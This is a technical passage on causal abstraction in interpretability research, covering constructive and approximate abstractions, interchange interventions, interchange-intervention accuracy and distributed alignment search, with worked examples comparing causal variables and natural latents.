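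High-level variables that share low-level parts can cause trouble even when every high-level intervention is available. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent bits, and let the high-level variables be "x₁ or x₃" and "x₂ or x₃". Setting x₃ to 0 translates to no high-level intervention, because both high-level variables can still take either value, but it makes both less likely to be 1.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, plus a cluster of leftovers that the high-level model ignores. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster. In the adder, S has the cluster {x, y}, while z and the output each have their own. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice, and all the examples they discuss from Rubenstein and colleagues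 satisfy it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* also treats it as the central notion and as particularly useful for AI models.

### Changing a rule instead of replacing it

The interventions in these definitions overwrite a variable with a constant. This is too blunt for neural networks, where a concept is often spread across many units that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example in which two hidden units store two bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

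Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Changing the first bit from 0 to 1 means adding 0.94 to Y₁ and subtracting 0.34 from Y₂. Overwriting both units with constants would also erase the second bit.

Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a more general kind of change, called an interventional. It replaces the rules for some variables with new rules that can depend on the old ones. For example, an interventional could fix one digit of a number and leave the other digits as they were.

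Such changes can be almost anything, and many don't behave like setting a variable. Setting a variable twice has the same effect as setting it once to the later value, but flipping a bit twice restores the original. Geiger and colleagues single out families in which changes to different targets can happen in either order with the same result, and a later change to the same target replaces an earlier one. They prove that any family built from individual changes with these properties has the same structure as ordinary interventions on some set of variables. In the tilted example, rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives those variables. A constructive abstraction can then use them, even though neither bit has a unit of its own.

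They also break constructive abstraction into three operations. Marginalising removes some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Merging variables replaces a cluster with a single variable whose value records the value of every variable in the cluster. Merging values treats some of a variable's values as the same. In the adder, merging x and y gives a variable with four values, and merging (0, 1) with (1, 0) turns it into S. Combining these operations can produce any division of the variables into clusters, with a summary for each.

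Merging values is a familiar issue in the philosophy of causation. Geiger and colleagues mention Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives a better explanation than one that distinguishes every shade.

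To show all three operations at work, Geiger and colleagues use a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = x₁ + x₂

and the output is half their sum. For inputs 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. Marginalising h₃ makes the output depend on x₁ and x₂ directly. Merging h₁ and h₂ gives one variable, and merging its values reduces it to a single bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The final model outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0.

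The last step isn't exact under all interventions, though. If we keep the inputs at 7 and 4 but overwrite h₁ with 5 and h₂ with 0, the network outputs 8. The bit is still 1, so the simple model outputs 7. The two models agree for every choice of inputs, but for them to agree when the middle variable is changed, that variable would have to store the size of the difference as well as its sign.

### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

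Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. If they are right, the variables of any high-level model that supports all interventions must be built from separate groups of parts.

Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, his review of their paper. He pointed out that there are two standard ways to describe a fluid in detail, both containing the same information. One tracks the position and momentum of every particle, and the other tracks the density of mass and momentum at every place. The usual equations for fluids group the detailed variables by place. In the particle description, no fixed grouping can do this, because particles move from place to place. Wentworth thought that the fluid equations were an abstraction of both descriptions but a constructive abstraction of only the second.

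A commenter who was doing research under Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher who works on causation, asked to see the full counterexample. The commenter had also expected the conjecture to be false, but every attempted counterexample either wasn't a strong abstraction or contained a causal loop. Wentworth then found that the fluid example fails too, because the fluid model isn't a τ-abstraction of the particles. He took this as a sign that the definition covers a considerably narrower range of cases than he had thought.

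He replaced it with an example in which the low-level model randomly shuffles a set of variables and then computes something from each. The high-level model does the same computation without the shuffling. He invited readers to look for flaws in the example.

A two-bit version is small enough to check by hand. The low-level model has independent bits x₁ and x₂, a switch σ, and two outputs y₁ and y₂. When σ is 0, y₁ copies x₁ and y₂ copies x₂. When σ is 1, y₁ copies x₂ and y₂ copies x₁. The high-level model contains x₁, x₂, and two variables, z₁ and z₂, that always copy x₁ and x₂ respectively. The map τ computes z₁ and z₂ from y₁ and y₂, swapping them back when σ is 1.

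Setting z₁ alone requires either setting σ to 0 and overwriting y₁, or setting σ to 1 and overwriting y₂. Changing only σ translates as doing nothing, which is correct because τ undoes the swap either way. Overwriting only y₁ has no translation, since it would affect z₁ or z₂ depending on σ. The remaining combinations produce no conflicts either, so this is a strong abstraction. But it isn't constructive, because z₁ and z₂ both depend on σ, y₁ and y₂. Choosing a different τ doesn't help. Each output sometimes follows x₁ and sometimes x₂, so no fixed clusters can give one variable that always follows x₁ and another that always follows x₂.

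So the conjecture is false in its simplest form, and the open question is which technical conditions would make it true. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves that a strong abstraction is constructive if both models and τ are linear and no causal paths cancel each other out. The scrambled example isn't linear, because the switch determines which input each output copies.

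Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, also say they can describe strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Their examples involve concepts stored along tilted or overlapping directions, much like the two bits in Geiger and colleagues' network. These examples don't settle the original question, because no intervention of the kind Beckers and Halpern consider sets one tilted bit alone. Overwriting one unit fixes neither bit, and overwriting both units fixes both bits.

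Wentworth also suggested letting the clusters depend on the values of the variables, and he knew of no counterexample to this weaker version of the conjecture. This version would cover the scrambled bits, where z₁ comes from a single output once σ is known.

### Approximate abstraction

Hardly any high-level model of a real system satisfies these definitions exactly. Even the ideal gas law is only approximately true of real gases. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) takes its main example from the climate. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid covering the equatorial Pacific. An earlier project had used them to build a high-level model with one wind variable and one temperature variable, and one value of the temperature variable matched El Niño. The model's predictions were informative but not exact.

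To measure the error, the researcher chooses a distance between high-level states, such as the difference in degrees between two temperatures. The choice depends on what the model is for, and variables that don't matter for that purpose can have a weight of zero. For each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside influences, the two routes give two high-level states. The error of the abstraction is the largest distance between the two states across all these cases, under the translation of the outside influences that makes this largest distance as small as possible. If the error is zero, the high-level model is an exact τ-abstraction.

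For example, a high-level model of the adder with output x + 2y + z could use S and output z, 1 + z or 3 + z when S is 0, 1 or 2. It is right in every case except x = 0 and y = 1, where it outputs 1 + z instead of 2 + z, so its worst-case error is 1.

Worst cases can be misleading, however. Someone who sets a room to 70°F is not considering superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. A heater with a fan, for example, will probably warm the room fairly evenly. For each high-level intervention, the researcher averages the distance over these low-level ways and over the outside influences. The error is the largest of these averages. In the adder, if people set S to 1 by choosing x = 1 and y = 0 in 99% of cases,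 the error falls from 1 to 0.01. If they use the two ways equally often, the error is 0.5.

For people who mainly want to avoid serious mistakes, Beckers and colleagues also define the error between two models at the same level of detail as the probability that the distance exceeds some threshold. They note that the same idea extends to abstractions. Geiger and colleagues generalise further by letting the researcher choose a probability distribution over all interventions, a measure of similarity and a statistic such as the average. The standard score for testing causal abstractions on neural networks is a special case of their definition.

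An approximate abstraction can also come from combining an exact abstraction with an approximation. For example, a physicist might first assume that gas molecules collide without friction and then summarise their kinetic energy as a temperature. The size of the error depends on the order of the two steps. If a high-level model is an exact abstraction, replacing it with another whose predictions are always within α of its own gives an error of at most α. If the approximation happens at the low level, the error can be larger by a factor that depends on how much τ stretches distances. Two low-level states may be close together by the low-level measure while their summaries are far apart by the high-level one.

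### Merging values that have different effects

An approximate abstraction allows for a summary that is sometimes wrong. Alternatively, we can redefine high-level interventions so that the summary is right again.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, start from a requirement called the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values can have the same summary only if they have the same effects on everything downstream, at the level of detail that the high-level model keeps. The adder satisfies this condition, but the version with 2y and the single bit in the network that finds the larger number both violate it.

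Violations are common in science. For example, total cholesterol combines two types, HDL and LDL, but HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type goes up. Methods that compress images or other large datasets also discard information, and the condition fails if any of it affects what happens next.

Checking the condition is also difficult, because researchers seldom know the true low-level model. In *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) restate an earlier result that, without further knowledge of the system, only a summary that merges no values is guaranteed to satisfy the condition. They give the example of two images that show the same picture of an animal at different angles. Merging them is harmless if the label records whether the animal is a cat or a dog,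 but not if it records whether the animal is lying on its side. A researcher who knows that rotation doesn't affect the label can safely merge the rotated versions, and Kroeger and colleagues use such known invariances to learn smaller summaries that still satisfy the condition.

Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to use summaries that violate it. Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. The first two plans are cheap and the third is expensive, so an analyst decides to record only "cheap" or "expensive". The companies offer the plans at different rates:

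| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Company B | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of approval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Giving a customer a cheap plan has no single effect on approval, because the probability of approval is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which cheap plan the customer gets. Xia and Bareinboim treat the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions it could stand for, with each plan as likely as it normally is given its causes. At company A, 80% of cheap plans are plan 1, so the probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B, it is 0.26. The overall probability depends on each company's share of the customers, and is 0.50 if the shares are equal and about 0.60 if company A has 70%.

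They call the resulting high-level model a projected abstraction. The information that the summary loses, here the difference between plans 1 and 2, becomes part of the model's outside influences. The company affects approval only through the plan in the detailed model, but it also has a direct effect in the high-level model, because knowing the company helps to predict which cheap plan a customer has. An analyst who kept the original diagram would wrongly conclude that a cheap plan has the same effect at both companies. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding the missing arrows and an algorithm that constructs a projected abstraction from any detailed model and any summary of this clustered kind. The projected abstraction gives correct answers to every question that the high-level variables can express, including questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

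But the answers are correct only under the lottery interpretation. If company A stopped offering plan 2, the effect of "giving a customer a cheap plan" at that company would rise from 0.74 to 0.9, although neither plan had changed. Other reasonable ways to choose the lottery would give different numbers. Kroeger and colleagues, two of whom also developed projected abstractions, note that the approach needs additional assumptions and lets researchers work out fewer causal effects from data.

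### Errors in distance and errors in bits

The error of an approximate abstraction is measured as a distance, while the errors of a natural latent are measured in bits. If a high-level model always predicts, with complete certainty, a temperature 0.1 degrees too high, its error by distance is 0.1 degrees, which is fine for most purposes. Its error in bits is infinite, because the KL divergence is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to something that happens.

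Uncertainty can also be small when a mistake is expensive. For the ball that rarely moves between two boxes, the uncertainty about where it started is only 0.011 bits, whether a wrong guess costs a penny or a million dollars. An average distance would account for the cost, and a worst-case distance would ignore how rare the mistake is.

Errors in bits are easier to combine because they add, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and they don't require a choice of distance measure. Errors measured as distances can grow when a researcher moves from one level to another, and they mean little until the researcher has chosen the distance measure, the allowed interventions and, for averages, the probability of each intervention.

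If a latent has small errors in bits, any other latent that explains the same observables nearly determines it. But those errors describe the system's normal behavior, and an intervention can put the system in a state that almost never occurs on its own, so they don't limit how wrong a prediction could be after an intervention. In causal abstraction, a small worst-case distance limits that error for every allowed intervention. It doesn't guarantee that someone else's model contains the same high-level variables, since a single low-level model can have many exact abstractions, including itself.

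## Interchange interventions: testing a causal abstraction inside a network

The strictest definitions of causal abstraction require the two models to agree after every intervention that has a translation. Nobody can check this on a real network, because a large network has a vast number of hidden units, each of which can take a vast number of values. Most combinations of those values also never occur when the network runs normally. Researchers therefore test a smaller set of changes, called interchange interventions, which overwrite part of the hidden state only with values that the network itself computes on another input.

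### The procedure step by step

The researcher has to propose an algorithm before the test can start. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first says what the network computes and then looks for where it does so. For the three-bit adder, the steps are as follows:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model. Here it computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.
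2. Choose which part of the network's hidden state corresponds to S. The inputs and outputs of the two models already match up, so only the variables in between need a location.
3. Pick two inputs, called the base and the source. Run the network on the source and record the part of the hidden state chosen for S.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded value and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
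5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs match.

Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 1, 0). The algorithm keeps z = 1 from the base, takes S = 2 from the source and outputs 3. In ordinary runs, the base gives 1 and the source gives 2, so a network that outputs 3 after the swap must have combined the sum from the source with the last bit from the base.

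In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use ordinary runs to determine which hidden values stand for S = 2, so the researcher doesn't have to specify them in advance. Any value the network computes at the chosen location when S is 2 stands for 2. If two inputs produce the same hidden value but different values of S in the algorithm, that hidden value gets two labels and the abstraction fails at that location.

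Interchange interventions can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the network first computes T = y + z and then adds x, but the hidden layer stores only S and z. The sources (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then produce the same hidden state, although T is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With (0, 0, 0) as the base, the rival algorithm predicts an output of 0 for the first source and 1 for the second. But the network must give the same output for both, whichever part of the layer the researcher takes to represent T.

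Interchange interventions can also detect a summary that merges too many values, such as the single bit that replaced a pair of hidden units in the network that finds the larger of two numbers. If the base input is 7 and 4 and the source input is 9 and 4, the bit is the same in both runs, but copying the pair's values from the source run into the base run changes the network's output.

But interchange interventions cannot detect some failures. At least one unit in that pair is zero for every input, so swapping the pair cannot show what happens when both are positive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features* that constructive abstraction covers such cases too, because it requires agreement for every compatible pair of interventions, including those that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls the weaker relation interchange abstraction.

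### Interchange-intervention accuracy

The standard score is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For one high-level variable V, it is

IIA = (1 / |I|²) × Σ 1[ N(b, V ← s) = A(b, V ← s) ]

The sum runs over every base b and source s in the set of inputs I, and |I| is the number of inputs. N(b, V ← s) is the network's output on b after the part of its state aligned with V takes the value it has on s. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The criterion for equality depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026) states in its definition.

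Swapping k variables from k different sources raises the number of combinations to |I|^(k+1). One of Geiger and colleagues' examples has only 81 inputs but 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of the combinations.

In terms of approximate abstraction, 1 − IIA is the average distance between the results of the two routes, if the distance is 0 when two outputs match and 1 when they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm agree in ordinary use.

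Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so a high score can hide a consistent failure on a rare kind of input. It also doesn't measure the size of a mistake, so an adder that is off by 1 scores no better than one that is off by 100.

To see the score in practice, suppose a network solves the adder with two hidden units that each mix S with z:

h₁ = S + z, h₂ = S − z, output = h₁

For the base (0, 0, 1), the units are 1 and −1. For the source (1, 1, 0), both are 2. The algorithm predicts 3. Overwriting h₁ with 2 gives an output of 2, and overwriting h₂ with 2 leaves the output at 1, so neither unit is the right location for S.

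The intervention works if we describe the point (h₁, h₂) with different coordinates, where S is half the sum of the units and z is half their difference. The base has S = 0 and z = 1, and the source has S = 2 and z = 0. Replacing only S gives S = 2 and z = 1, which converts back to h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. The network then outputs 3, as predicted.

With eight possible inputs there are 64 pairs of base and source, so the scores are easy to calculate in full:

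| Part of the hidden state swapped | Output in the example (prediction: 3) | Accuracy over all 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 50% |
| h₂ | 1 | 37.5% |
| Both units | 2 | 50% |
| The S coordinate | 3 | 100% |

The output of this network doesn't depend on h₂, so swapping h₂ never changes it. The swap still scores 37.5% because the base and source have the same sum in that share of pairs. A score therefore means little without a baseline. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) estimated baselines by swapping along randomly chosen directions in a language model, and got about 50% for two of their hypotheses and 60% for two others.

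The network's mistakes also tend to limit the score of an algorithm that is always right. The language model in that study answered 85% of the questions correctly, so such an algorithm will rarely match it much more often than that. The score can still reach 100% if the proposed algorithm makes the same mistakes as the network.

### Distributed alignment search

In the adder, the new coordinates come from rotating the axes by 45 degrees. (Strictly, the rotated coordinates are √2 × S and −√2 × z, but swapping a multiple of S is the same as swapping S.) The rotation is a simple alignment map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines as an invertible function from the hidden states at each layer to an equally long list of new variables. The researcher applies the map, swaps some of the new variables and reverses the map, so that the rest of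 the network receives a hidden state in its usual form.

Rotations are the most common choice of map. They suit the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts along directions in the space of hidden states. A concept stored nonlinearly would need a more flexible map. Some restriction is still necessary, because Sutter and colleagues prove that with arbitrary maps almost any network can match any algorithm.

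We could work out the adder's rotation from the formulas, but nobody knows the rotation for a trained network in advance. Early studies tried many groups of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation.

DAS needs a set of examples, each made up of a base, a source and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. It then adjusts the rotation to make the network's output after the swap as close as possible to that target. If R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, swapping the subspace they span changes the hidden state to

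h = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source. This is the form that *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses. The part of the state inside the subspace comes from the source and the rest stays as it was in the base. For the adder, R is the single direction (1, 1)/√2, and the formula turns (1, −1) into (3, 1), as before.

The quantity that DAS minimises is

L(R) = Σ CE( N_R(b, V ← s), A(b, V ← s) )

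summed over the training examples. N_R is the network's output distribution after the swap along R, and CE is the cross-entropy. For an algorithm with a definite answer, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that answer. DAS doesn't maximise accuracy directly because accuracy changes in jumps, which gives no hint about which way to turn the rotation when it is slightly wrong.

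A smooth measure of error does provide that hint. Suppose we swap a single direction in the adder and measure the average squared difference between the network's output and the prediction. Swapping along the h₁ axis gives an error of 0.5. Turning the direction 30 degrees towards h₂ reduces the error to 0.08, and at 45 degrees the error is zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error, can follow this slope to the right direction.

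The search changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. Researchers can also use the same kind of objective to train the network to store a variable where they want it, but then the result is no longer a finding about the original network.

The researcher also has to fix the location and size of the subspace before each run. Both choices can matter a great deal, as Geiger and colleagues' 2023 experiments show. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each pair, recording whether its objects match. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS scored 0.88 in the first layer with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. With eight coordinates per variable, it scored only 0.57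 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The best score from trying groups of ordinary units in the first layer was 0.60.

A larger subspace can score worse. In the adder, swapping one direction gives a perfect score, but swapping the whole two-dimensional state also replaces z, and the score falls to 50%. Researchers usually try several sizes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tried every size up to 8 or 16, depending on the task, and reported the best-scoring one, which was usually the largest.

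Trying every size is impractical for a large network, since a full search over 1,024 coordinates would take 1,024 runs. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns the size together with the rotation. It puts the rotated coordinates in order and gives each variable a block with adjustable boundaries. Early in training the boundaries are blurred, so a coordinate near one takes a mixture of the source's value and the base's value. As training continues, the boundaries sharpen until every coordinate takes its value entirely from one or the other. In the successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the available space.

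A flexible search can fit its training examples without finding anything general. The rotation in Wu and colleagues' study had 16.8 million adjustable parameters. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a fit to 16 examples got all of them right but scored 0.688 on new ones, so that paper used 128 examples instead. The scores for the small networks above are somewhat inflated because they were measured on training data and each is the best of three runs.

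A subspace that DAS finds might appear to store whether two objects match when it only stores the objects themselves, and later layers make the comparison. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation within the subspace for "the first pair matches" and trying to swap the identity of the first object alone. The scores were 0.50 or 0.51, about chance, which suggests that the network had already compared the objects and had not kept their identities in this subspace.

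Wu and colleagues argue that a perfect score identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is harder to interpret because the algorithm may be wrong, the variable may be in another layer or stored in a way that no rotation can isolate, or gradient descent may have converged to a poor solution.

### Can causal abstraction cover all of interpretability?

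Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network uses by studying its internal workings. In the December 2023 talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger said of the field that "everything in it can be understood within the framework of causal abstraction". This is the strongest claim that anyone has made for the approach. *Causal Abstraction* (2025) defends a version of it by describing about a dozen methods, each as a comparison between a network and a simpler causal model.

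A method can fit into the framework even if it ignores the inside of the network, because the researcher can choose the high-level model, the maps, the interventions and the measure of error. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues treat it as an abstraction with one arrow, from input to output, and acknowledge that it reveals nothing about the causal structure in between. The full test includes a proposed algorithm and matching interventions on both models, and it is more useful to ask how much of that test a method includes than whether the method fits the framework.

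Activation patching comes closest. It usually means overwriting part of a network's hidden state with its value on another input, which is an interchange intervention, though some researchers use the term more loosely for almost any change to the hidden state. Patching studies often have no algorithm that predicts the result. Many instead measure how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one part of the network, which is called causal mediation analysis. This differs from the mediation condition for natural latents, which concerns independence between observables.

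Geiger and colleagues prove that if the input's whole effect on the output passes through a hidden vector, the network can be abstracted as a chain from the input to that vector to the output. In the adder, changing the input from the base to the source changes the output from 1 to 2, and so does replacing only h₁ with its value from the source. The two changes also give the same output for every other pair of inputs, so the whole effect passes through h₁. The chain is therefore a correct abstraction, but its middle variable is h₁, which mixes S and z. Patching has located the information flow but hasn't separated the quantities that the algorithm uses.

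Ablation fits causal abstraction more loosely. The researcher disables part of the network, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees which abilities suffer. Geiger and colleagues represent this with a high-level model that has an input, an output and a switch. The model gives the network's normal output when the switch is off and the damaged behavior the researcher expects when it is on.

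If we set the S coordinate of the adder to zero, for instance, the output becomes z. The high-level model then outputs x + y + z with the switch off and z with it on. This is an exact abstraction, but it has no variable for the sum. Geiger and colleagues concede that ablation in general can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. The researcher also has to predict the outputs before seeing them, because a fixed ablation always produces some pattern of outputs, and a rule for the switch written afterward can always be made to match it perfectly.

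Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connections that is enough to produce some behavior. It uses the same three-variable model, and here the switch cuts every connection outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing, a more elaborate test based on resampling, also fits this model.

Sparse autoencoders, unlike DAS, don't require a proposed algorithm. A sparse autoencoder encodes a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then decodes the list to reconstruct the state. Researchers train it to reconstruct accurately while keeping most of the features at zero. If the reconstruction were perfect, Geiger and colleagues could treat encoding and decoding as an invertible map and its inverse, and swap features as DAS swaps rotated coordinates. They note that the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so the features represent the network's state only approximately.

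Better reconstruction wouldn't remove the whole difficulty, because there are far more features than hidden units. Two hidden units can't store three numbers that vary independently, so changing one feature and leaving the others alone can produce a combination of feature values that doesn't correspond to any hidden state. The features also come without meanings, so a researcher still has to match them with the variables of some algorithm and test the match with interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that training a sparse autoencoder shows that a sparse set of features reconstructs the data well, but not that the set is unique. They also argue that ablating a circuit shows what that ablation does on the prompts tested, but not whether the behavior depends on that circuit alone.

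Probes, small models trained to read a concept from a hidden state, show why interventions matter here. In the adder, h₂ provides 0.81 of the 1.5 bits of information in S, so a probe could predict S from it fairly well even though h₂ has no effect on the output. In the talk where he made his claim about the whole field, Geiger also said that probes are not really going to identify the mechanisms researchers are looking for. In the 2025 paper, probes are useful as a source of candidate directions that interchange interventions can then test.

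Activation steering changes a network's behavior by adding a fixed vector to the hidden state, and it can work through units that play no part in normal operation. Suppose a unit has the same value for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Steering can control the network through this unit, but an interchange intervention on it has no effect because the base and source values are always equal. Geiger and colleagues can include steering in their framework by defining the high-level interventions to match it. They accept that someone who uses only such interventions may learn how to control a network's reasoning but will not learn how the network reasons.

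## Where shared information and causal role come apart

Temperature fits both theories well, but the definitions don't guarantee that a variable carrying shared information also has a causal role, or the reverse. In the three-bit adder, the sum S has a clear causal role but isn't a natural latent. Adding two spare units to the adder gives a natural latent with no causal role. These calculations aren't from either literature, but they can be checked by hand.

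### A causal variable that is not a natural latent

The adder's inputs are three independent fair bits, x, y and z. It computes S = x + y, then outputs S + z. S belongs to an exact causal abstraction, but whether it is a natural latent depends on the observables. The obvious choice is to take (x, y) as one observable and the output as the other, since S comes between them in the calculation.

S mediates exactly. Once S is known, the output depends only on z, which is independent of x and y. The pair (x, y) also determines S, so one side of redundancy holds exactly. The output, however, often leaves S uncertain:

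| Output | Probability | Possible values of S | Uncertainty about S (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 (probability 1/3) or 1 (2/3) | 0.918 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 (probability 2/3) or 2 (1/3) | 0.918 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |

H(S | output) = 3/4 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits. S has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the output provides 0.81 bits of information about S. Nearly half of the uncertainty remains, so redundancy fails by a wide margin.

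Only the largest variable that two observables each determine can satisfy both conditions exactly. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* describes a way to find it.

The method in that 2017 paper is to draw a line between a value of one observable and a value of the other whenever the two can occur together. A variable that both observables determine can't change along a line, so it has the same value throughout a chain of lines. In the adder, (0, 0) occurs with outputs 0 and 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur with outputs 1 and 2, and (1, 1) occurs with outputs 2 and 3. These lines connect all the values, so the only variables that both observables determine are constants. A constant can't mediate between the observables, because they share 0.81 bits of information, so this pair has no exact natural latent.

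S isn't a good approximate one either. Its total error is 0.69 bits, only a little better than the 0.81 bits for a constant.

The same difficulty arises with logical ANDs as with sums. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) takes three independent fair bits, A, B and C, and forms two observables, "A AND B" and "A AND C". A affects both observables and accounts for all the dependence between them. But an observable that equals 0 leaves A uncertain, and any quantity that each observable determines on its own is again a constant.

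S does satisfy the criterion Wentworth proposed in 2020, which requires a good summary of X to keep all the information X carries about distant variables. The probability distribution over outputs depends on x and y only through S and is different for each value of S, so any coarser summary would lose information about the output. Redundancy also requires that S be recoverable from the output alone. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, because it considers how intervening on S affects the output.

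### Three adders with the same sum

Changing how much z contributes to the output can make S recoverable without changing what S does:

| Output | H(S given output), bits | Information shared by (x, y) and output, bits | Largest variable that both determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| S + z | 0.69 | 0.81 | A constant (0 bits) |
| S + 2z | 0.25 | 1.25 | Whether S is odd (1 bit) |
| S + 3z | 0 | 1.5 | S (1.5 bits) |

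Suppose each output is S + 3z. When S = 0, the output is 0 or 3; when S = 1, it is 1 or 4; and when S = 2, it is 2 or 5. No two values of S share an output, so each output determines S. Since mediation still holds, S is an exact natural latent.

The middle row is a partial success. The output is odd exactly when S is odd, so both observables determine the parity of S. But an output of 0 rules out S = 2 and an output of 4 rules out S = 0, so the observables still share a quarter of a bit of information once the parity is known, and no exact natural latent exists.

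In all three adders, raising S by 1 raises the output by 1, and S is an equally exact causal abstraction.

How often each input value occurs also affects how close S is to being a natural latent. If z is 1 in only 1% of runs of the original adder, H(S | output) falls from 0.69 to 0.06 bits, and S becomes a fairly good approximate natural latent, even though the system's rules haven't changed. S also becomes nearly a natural latent if x and y stay fixed while the adder runs ten times with a fresh z each time, and the ten outputs together count as one observable. Someone who sees all ten outputs is uncertain about S only if z was the same every time, so H(S | ten outputs) is about 0.0013 bits.

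### A natural latent with no causal role

A network that computes the original adder could also have two units, n₁ and n₂, that each copy x but have no outgoing connections. The output would get x by another route.

Let the two units, n₁ and n₂, be the observables, and let F be the bit they both store. Each unit determines F, so redundancy holds exactly. Once F is known, both units are fixed, so they are independent given F and mediation also holds exactly. F is therefore an exact natural latent. But replacing the values of n₁ and n₂ with their values from any other input leaves the output unchanged.

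Suppose a researcher proposes that the network computes F + y + z, with F stored in these units. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 50%, because the swap doesn't change the network's output, so the proposed model is right only when the base and source have the same x, which happens in half of all pairs. A high-level model in which F affects nothing would score 100%. Causal abstraction therefore allows a model to include F, as long as it has no arrow from F to the output.

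Rewiring the network shows why no test of shared information could detect the difference. If we cut the other route for x and make the output (n₁ + n₂)/2 + y + z, every variable still has the same value as before on every input in ordinary runs. The joint distribution over the inputs, the units and the output is therefore identical in the two networks, and so are the natural latents for any choice of observables. But with (0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source, giving the two units their source values leaves the first network's output at 1 and changes the second's to 2.

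Trained networks show similar gaps between stored information and causal effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping object tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes were less accurate, yet moving one object's token from an image with two objects to an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the shape at that position was the same in both images.

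The count in the final layers resembles F, since many tokens each nearly determine it. It may not be a natural latent, because tokens from the same image could share other information, such as the positions of the shapes. Huang and Chang didn't test mediation. Their probes were linear, so a low score in the middle layers doesn't show that the count was absent.

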